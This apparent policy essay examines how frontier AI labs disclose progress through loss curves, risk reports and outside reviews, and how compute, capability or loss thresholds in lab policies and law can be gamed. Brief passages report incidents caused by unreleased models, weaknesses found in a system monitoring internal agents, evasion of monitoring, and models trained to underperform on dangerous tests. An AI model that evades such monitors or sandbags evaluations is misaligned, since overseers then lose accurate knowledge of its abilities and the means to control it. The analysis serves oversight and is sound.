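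Midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion on the matter, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. Computing power used for safety can't be used to build stronger models, so the division would have been better evidence of the company's priorities than any statement about them.

Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report. A less drastic remedy is to let more than one organisation see the hidden evidence. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If the evaluators separately reached similar conclusions, outsiders would have less need to trust any one of them, though Anthropic would still control who got access.

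### The exchange of loss curves

OpenAI did the opposite on 22 November, when it published its record of pretraining loss from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased model. Pachocki said the urgency of agreeing on shared safety measures outweighed the harm from informing competitors. Anthropic published its own loss curve twelve days later, on the day White refused the committee's request. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) said the company was "responding in kind".

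The last three models in Anthropic's data were internal ones from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's Chinese account of the data release, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored clearly higher on capability than Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

The two decisions of 4 December are somewhat at odds. Nathan Calvin, quoted in Mowshowitz's collection of reactions to OpenAI's record, suspects that the unredacted METR report contained equivalent loss figures for Claude, though he says he has no private information. If he is right, Anthropic published in December some of what it had considered too sensitive in November. That could be reasonable, because OpenAI's disclosure had changed what Anthropic might gain by publishing, but it would also suggest that publishing was less harmful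 than Anthropic had implied.

### What a rival can learn from a curve

A rival can learn how fast a lab is improving. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. This means the typical probability its models gave to the correct next fragment of text rose by about 2% a year before that date and about 17% a year after it. A lab whose own loss fell much more slowly in 2026 would have reason to worry that it was missing something.

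A rival would learn more from the unreleased model's loss. If it were 0.03 lower than that of OpenAI's best public model, the rival could divide that gap by the recent rate of improvement, 0.156 a year, and estimate that OpenAI was about ten weeks ahead of its own products. The rival would then know roughly what its next model had to beat.

But a rival can't tell from the curves which lab is ahead. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so rivals can compare only the shapes of the curves. The curves also don't show the data, the design of the models or the methods behind an improvement.

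A steep curve can also be easy to misread. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, some of the fall in 2026 was catching up, and a rival who projected it forward would overestimate OpenAI. gw doesn't claim to know this is true, but thinks it is the leading explanation. Mowshowitz also mentions Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape might come from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI admits it had only a small amount of test text.

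Loss also doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the figures Kaplan used to explain why a limit based on loss alone would work badly. On Anthropic's capability index, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5, although their losses were almost the same. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so someone who had only the loss curve would have ranked them in the wrong order.

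Anthropic published capability scores next to its losses, which let rivals see roughly how much of its progress came from each stage of training. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. According to 机器之心, he remarked that people often overestimate this number. The disclosure may help followers more than the curve does, because a lab with fewer chips now knows that it can get close to the frontier without a much larger training run, although it still has to work out how.

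### Safety, reciprocity and publicity

Pachocki said his motive was safety, and part of the record supports that. OpenAI included almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, in which its pretraining had barely improved. A company interested only in looking strong might have left those years out, although they make the later fall look more dramatic. The data was also clearly useful for negotiating common limits, since labs can't agree on a limit that none of them will measure in public.

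Reciprocity explains the timing of Anthropic's response better than safety alone does. Anthropic had the same safety reasons before OpenAI published, but it responded only afterwards, when people were comparing the two companies. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to follow, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thanked OpenAI for sharing "More than Anthropic did!" In Kocourek's model of a patent race, a firm that learns of its rival's success never reveals its own. Anthropic did respond after OpenAI published, which suggests it cared about audiences other than OpenAI, or wanted further disclosures from OpenAI in return.

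Both companies also got good publicity. Raschka welcomed OpenAI's post as "great and rare transparency" and evidence that pretraining was still improving. Altman called it the most important thing the company had published in a while. Each record ended with a model better than anything customers could buy, which is an encouraging message for investors and recruits. Anthropic published its record two weeks after its share offering closed.

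Outsiders can't repeat either measurement, because they have neither the unreleased models nor the test text. The curves are therefore closer to unverified claims than to proof, though a false figure would now expose Anthropic to shareholder lawsuits. A lab can also easily say that publishing helps its competitors. The curves probably gave them only modest help, since they show results without methods, whereas METR had to leave out the analysis of what was driving or slowing progress at Anthropic.

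The labs' motives will be easier to judge when a curve flattens. A lab that mainly wants publicity will probably stop updating its record then, while one that wants common limits should keep updating it and let outsiders run the measurement on shared text. For now, the evidence fits a mixture of motives. Safety probably mattered in OpenAI's decision to go first, and Anthropic probably would not have published when it did without OpenAI's example.

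### What outsiders still don't know

A loss curve shows that a stronger model exists but not what the lab does with it. Anthropic proposes three further measurements: how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It has published its own first figures. Outsiders would also need to know when staff started using each model and what the model was allowed to do. Even a short delay in telling them matters, because Anthropic's index has recently been rising by about 29 points a year, according to dprkay. A three-month delay would hide about 7 points of progress, a third of the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

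These details matter to the public because a model can do harm outside the company before its release. Mills writes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spend three weeks inside the company testing its defences against such behaviour, and that they found weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected the live system, but METR had not verified this.

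Google has described some internal uses of AI, but only some time after they began. In May 2025 it announced AlphaEvolve, in which Gemini models write and improve algorithms. One of the resulting algorithms had already been running in Google's data centres for more than a year, saving an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power, and another had cut Gemini's training time by 1%. In September 2025, Google DeepMind said it would extend its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments, which committed it to examining such models but not to telling the public about them.

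Meta and xAI have disclosed less about their internal models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that the company had begun to see "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves, but he gave no measurement that anyone could check. xAI published a model card for Grok 4 in August 2025, about six weeks after releasing the model to the public, so the card didn't help outsiders learn what xAI was using before the launch.

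By early December 2026, none of these three companies seems to have published a record comparable to OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Under the unravelling argument, buyers would take their silence as a sign of weakness. But the two published curves can't be ranked against each other, so a third lab could have a stronger model than either company's and still gain little from proving how far the model's loss had fallen.

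## Rules that apply only to stronger models

A rule that applies only above a fixed threshold of ability or computing power gives labs a reason to stay just below it. Suppose a model above the threshold needs an extra month of tests and safeguards, and a month's delay costs the lab $1 billion. Releasing a model slightly above the threshold then costs $1 billion more than releasing one slightly below it, though the two are almost equally strong. The incentive is weaker for much stronger models, because no believable estimate would put them below the threshold.

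A lab can avoid a rule that applies only to stronger models without training a weaker one. It can quote the low end of an uncertain estimate, define the threshold narrowly, or use a test that is likely to miss what the model can do. Suppose a safety policy applies once a model succeeds at half of some class of dangerous tasks, and the model's true success rate is 60%. The model would have a less than 2% chance of scoring below half on a test of 100 tasks, but about a 17% chance on a test of ten. If the lab ran three ten-task tests and reported only the lowest score, it would have a 42% chance of staying below the threshold.

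### Where the lines are

The labs themselves set the first thresholds for stricter rules. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers specify in advance which abilities, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons, would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. Laws in California and the European Union instead base their thresholds on the amount of computation used in training, which is easier to measure than ability.

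| | Line | Main duties above it | Maximum penalty for misleading statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labs' own policies | An ability that the lab defines | Safeguards that the lab chooses | None under the policy itself |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Publish a report on each new model; companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework | $1 million per violation, for those larger companies |
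| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations in total | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bans large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The EU penalty covers breaches of the duties themselves, as well as incorrect or misleading information given in response to a Commission request.

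In the example above, a single $1 million fine is a thousandth of what the lab would save by avoiding a month's delay. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, which outweighs the saving if the chance of paying it is above two in three. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which may worry a lab more than the fine.

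The European threshold is also somewhat flexible. A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough. California's definition has no such exception for an unusually capable small model.

SB 53 gives the labs' own policies some legal force, since a large developer can be fined for breaking its framework. But the developer writes that framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, notes that Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. FutureSearch gives a roughly 30% chance that Google will report crossing one by late 2027. Google and Anthropic define their thresholds differently,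 so this doesn't show that Google's models help its researchers less than Anthropic's models help theirs.

### What counts as a frontier model

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Its system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests, called it "not a frontier model" but also described it as the company's largest language model. Critics found the two descriptions hard to reconcile, and OpenAI soon removed the first.

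Both descriptions were defensible. GPT-4.5 scored below OpenAI's reasoning models on most of the company's tests for dangerous abilities, so it did not extend the frontier in that sense. But a rule based on computing power would have covered it before many stronger models. OpenAI gained little from the label, because it had tested GPT-4.5 and published the results anyway.

The label mattered more two months later, when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was not a frontier model. GPT-4.1 scored 55% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with 38% for GPT-4.5. OpenAI could fairly point out that o3, released two days later with a system card, was stronger still, but the company had decided for itself which models were strong enough to need a public safety report.

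Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but published no model card for about three weeks, explaining that the release was "experimental". The delay therefore depended on what Google counted as a full release.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated its cybersecurity abilities as "High" under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required models with that rating to have safeguards against acting against their developers' wishes, and that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without them. OpenAI told Fortune that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. A company can therefore announce a high rating and still avoid some of the requirements that come with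 it by interpreting the other conditions narrowly.

Labs have also applied stronger safeguards to models that may not have required them. In May 2025 Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for its stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, but it released the model with them because it could not rule that out. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July.

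But announcing safeguards is easier than applying them everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in filtering that lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report, so it was at least willing to publish evidence that its precautions had fallen short.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

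The best-documented case of favourable wording near a safety threshold comes from the same risk report. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress, which METR calls an early-warning threshold. In Cotra's summary, meeting it requires two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its models to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI is causing the acceleration, rather than extra computing power or other inputs.

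The public report said "not yet by a factor of 2" but left out a sentence, included in the private version, that called a factor above 2 plausible. According to Brinsa, METR derived a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates. If a lab's best estimate is 1.9, with a normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 0.3, the true value is probably below 2 but has a 37% chance of being above it. The lab could accurately describe this result as "not yet by a factor of 2" or "plausibly above 2", but the two descriptions give very different impressions of whether it needs to act.

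In its review of the automated-research section, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because models should reach an early-warning threshold before they become dangerous.

The definition leaves room for disagreement. If the threshold compares total progress with the old rate, Anthropic was close to the required factor of 2 in October, according to the main estimate of 1.9 in METR's later assessment. If AI alone had to supply the doubling, the factor would be only about 1.7, because METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI. The result also depends on which earlier pace is used as the baseline. A lab whose models gain 30 points a year has doubled its speed if its best earlier pace was 15, but not if it was 18.

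The October figure also can't establish where Anthropic stood in July. Mowshowitz lists later estimates of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 in a card for a Haiku model, and then 1.9 from METR. The estimates rose as data from newer models arrived, so some of the evidence for a crossing did not exist when Anthropic wrote the August report.

Two news reports suggested a much larger change than there had been in the underlying estimates. In August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast. In November, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that the company was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year before.

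Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, broadly agreed with METR. According to an Associated Press report that Brinsa cites, he accepted that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought the size of the effect was hard to determine. Like the company, he defended the redactions as a way to keep useful details from other labs.

That defence is more convincing for training data than for the missing sentence. A rival that already knows Anthropic's speed-up is significant but probably below 2 learns almost nothing useful from hearing that it might be above 2. The sentence was much more informative for a reader judging whether Anthropic had met its own threshold.

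METR had found another error in Anthropic's favour earlier in the year. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion of very low risk based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

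By August, the tests had become less useful for a different reason. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of research ability had saturated, meaning its models scored near the maximum. Such tests can no longer show that a model is safely below a threshold, so the company had to rely more on judgment, where wording matters most.

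None of this proves that Anthropic chose the August wording to avoid its threshold. The sentence matched the company's central estimate, and Anthropic gave the less flattering version to an evaluator that could tell the public where the two differed. In the same report, Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the company with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. Earlier drafts, or messages about why the sentence on exceeding 2 was missing, would be much better evidence of intent.

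SB 53 would probably not prohibit wording like Anthropic's August sentence. California would have to show that the sentence was materially misleading about catastrophic risk or about Anthropic's compliance with its framework, and the company could respond that it had reported its best estimate in good faith. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which conveyed the uncertainty better than the August sentence had.

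### Strong models below 10²⁶ operations

A threshold based on computing power avoids arguments about whether a model is twice as useful as an older one, but it can miss strong models as training methods improve. This is already happening. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and some of those models had advanced the frontier.

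*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, so Anthropic was not hiding a large second stage. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the disclosure covers only "most" models, which could exclude the largest ones, Mythos and Fable. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that methods developed since then could produce an equally strong model with a third as many.

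If that guess is right, a future model as strong as Fable 5 could be right at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A lab could release it without the transparency report that SB 53 requires for models above that threshold, although a large developer that has trained any model above it must still have a safety framework. The EU's rules would cover the model, which would be well above their lower threshold.

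The same change weakens proposals for international limits on AI. backslashN worries that agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters could miss a country or company building a dangerous model in a smaller one. Nesov thinks this risk depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need. A fixed computing limit protects less each time a better method reduces that amount.

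There is only weak evidence that Anthropic trained models below the law's threshold partly to avoid the law. Efficient training saves money whether or not any law applies, and Anthropic already publishes long system cards, so escaping a legal duty to publish a report would save it little. A lab secretly trying to stay below the threshold would also have no reason to announce that its models were below it.

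Anthropic has even proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, which would cover more of its own models. This is some evidence that it isn't simply trying to avoid such rules, though it isn't conclusive. Anthropic already has the staff and procedures to comply, while a smaller competitor might have to build them from scratch, so the rule could burden rivals more than Anthropic even if Anthropic's support is sincere.

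A cluster of models just under the line would be better evidence of avoidance, just as taxpayers' reported incomes can bunch below the point where a higher tax rate starts. Suppose labs released 20 models trained with between 0.8 and 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the line had no effect, roughly half should fall on each side. A split of 17 below and three above would be suspicious. Labs don't publish precise enough figures for outsiders to run this test.

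### How a lab could game a limit on pretraining loss

Pretraining loss reflects gains from better methods as well as from more chips, so it might seem to solve this problem. When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record, he proposed that labs agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. Labs would not cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

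Kaplan welcomed shared measurements but saw several problems with using loss as a limit, besides the fact that it doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技, he objected that a lab could avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing, by changing its training so that the loss looked worse but the model was no weaker.

This could be easy to do. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.68, and its developer makes it shift 9% of the probability in every prediction to word fragments that never appear in the test. Each correct fragment now gets 91% of its former probability, which raises the loss by 0.094, to about 0.77. The model still ranks the other fragments in the same order, so it would usually choose the same next word. At OpenAI's recent rate of improvement, the change would hide about seven months of progress.

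An auditor with access to the model could detect this trick by recalculating the loss without the useless fragments. Subtler changes to the training data would be harder to find. For example, a lab could leave out text that resembles the test but has little effect on the abilities the lab cares about.

Labs could also disagree about whether a model has crossed the limit without anyone cheating, because they split text into fragments differently. If two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000, a lab that splits it into 1,250 fragments reports an average loss of 0.80 per fragment, while one that splits it into 1,600 reports 0.63. Only the second would have crossed a limit of 0.70. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more fragments per word than OpenAI, so a naive version of the limit would have restricted Anthropic first. OpenAI staff replied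 that they had made no specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was easy. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would largely remove the problem.

Critics disagree about how serious gaming would be. In a comment on the same post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a lab could surely raise its model's loss while giving up very little ability. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known test would be easy, but thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game. Capability tests can also be gamed, since a developer can train a model to answer dangerous questions badly. Whichever quantity a limit uses, a lab's own measurements become less reliable as the limit constrains the lab more.

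Stein-Perlman's broader objection to loss limits would apply even if every lab measured honestly. Labs that stop at a limit can keep discovering better training methods, so they might advance very quickly once it ends. Anyone who stole those methods could ignore the limit. He prefers caps on computing power, or a required delay between training a model and deploying it.

A limit could also push labs towards a riskier kind of training. 凤凰网科技 reports that Kaplan worries companies held back in pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training and found evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore track models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed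 up AI research. Anthropic and METR had struggled to determine whether that speedup was above or below 2.

### Whether claiming strength attracts restrictions

If governments restrict the labs that make the strongest claims about their models, labs have another reason to understate theirs. Anthropic's experience in the summer of 2026 appears to support this. After the company spent two months warning that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which interrupted public access for 18 days.

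The timing suggests that wider access is a more likely cause of the controls than Anthropic's claims. Anthropic made its most alarming announcement on 7 April, when it gave the preview to about 50 organisations, but the controls came within days of the public release on 9 June. A government reacting mainly to Anthropic's words had reason to act in April. Still, the April warnings may have made officials watch the June release more closely, and Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon may have made them less willing to trust the company.

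In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, even though it had not run a campaign like Anthropic's about the danger of its model. This suggests that officials cared about what the models could do. But OpenAI had also called GPT-5.6 Sol its strongest model yet, so the case doesn't show whether officials were responding to the model's strength or to OpenAI's claims about it. Telling these apart would take a similarly strong model that its developer had described modestly.

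Anthropic's loss was limited. In the running example, where a lab earns an extra $1 billion a month from having the best model, losing that model for 18 days would cost about $600 million. A lab that expected such a loss could not avoid it just by understating the model in its announcement, because officials and customers would discover the model's strength once they used it. Understating would help more with a model that stayed inside the company, because officials would have little besides the lab's own account to judge it by.

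### What auditors could check

Governments and labs have begun to add outside checks that make it riskier for a lab to give a convenient estimate of its model's abilities. In September 2026 several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are settled.

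An auditor with access to the right records could check a compute figure quite well. It could multiply the number of chips by their running time and typical speed, then compare the result with electricity use and payments to cloud suppliers. It could also confirm that a lab ran the tests it reported and did not leave out the highest scores. It would be much harder to decide whether AI sped up researchers by a factor of 1.9 or 2.1, because there is no record of how fast the same researchers would have worked without it.

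The terms of access matter as much as the auditor's skill. METR reviewed three pieces of Anthropic's work in the autumn of 2026 under quite different conditions:

| Review | Evidence from Anthropic | Anthropic's control over publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5.1 before release, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit the text, which METR then approved |
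| Misalignment section of the risk report, October | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing |
| Speed of AI research, November | Scores for unreleased models, training data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the best evidence |

METR (2026) describes the terms for Mythos 5.1. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that their conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review and that they expect different terms in future. Even if a lab never uses a veto, evaluators may avoid criticism that they expect the lab to block.

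The embedded evaluators Anthropic has promised could see a private estimate before the company wrote the public version, run their own tests on a model that had saturated the old ones, and record when staff first used the model. In the August case, an embedded evaluator could have asked for "roughly two" before publication, almost three months before METR's review appeared. Anthropic would still choose the evaluators, and it will still decide the final wording near a threshold unless they can publish a disagreement even when the company objects.
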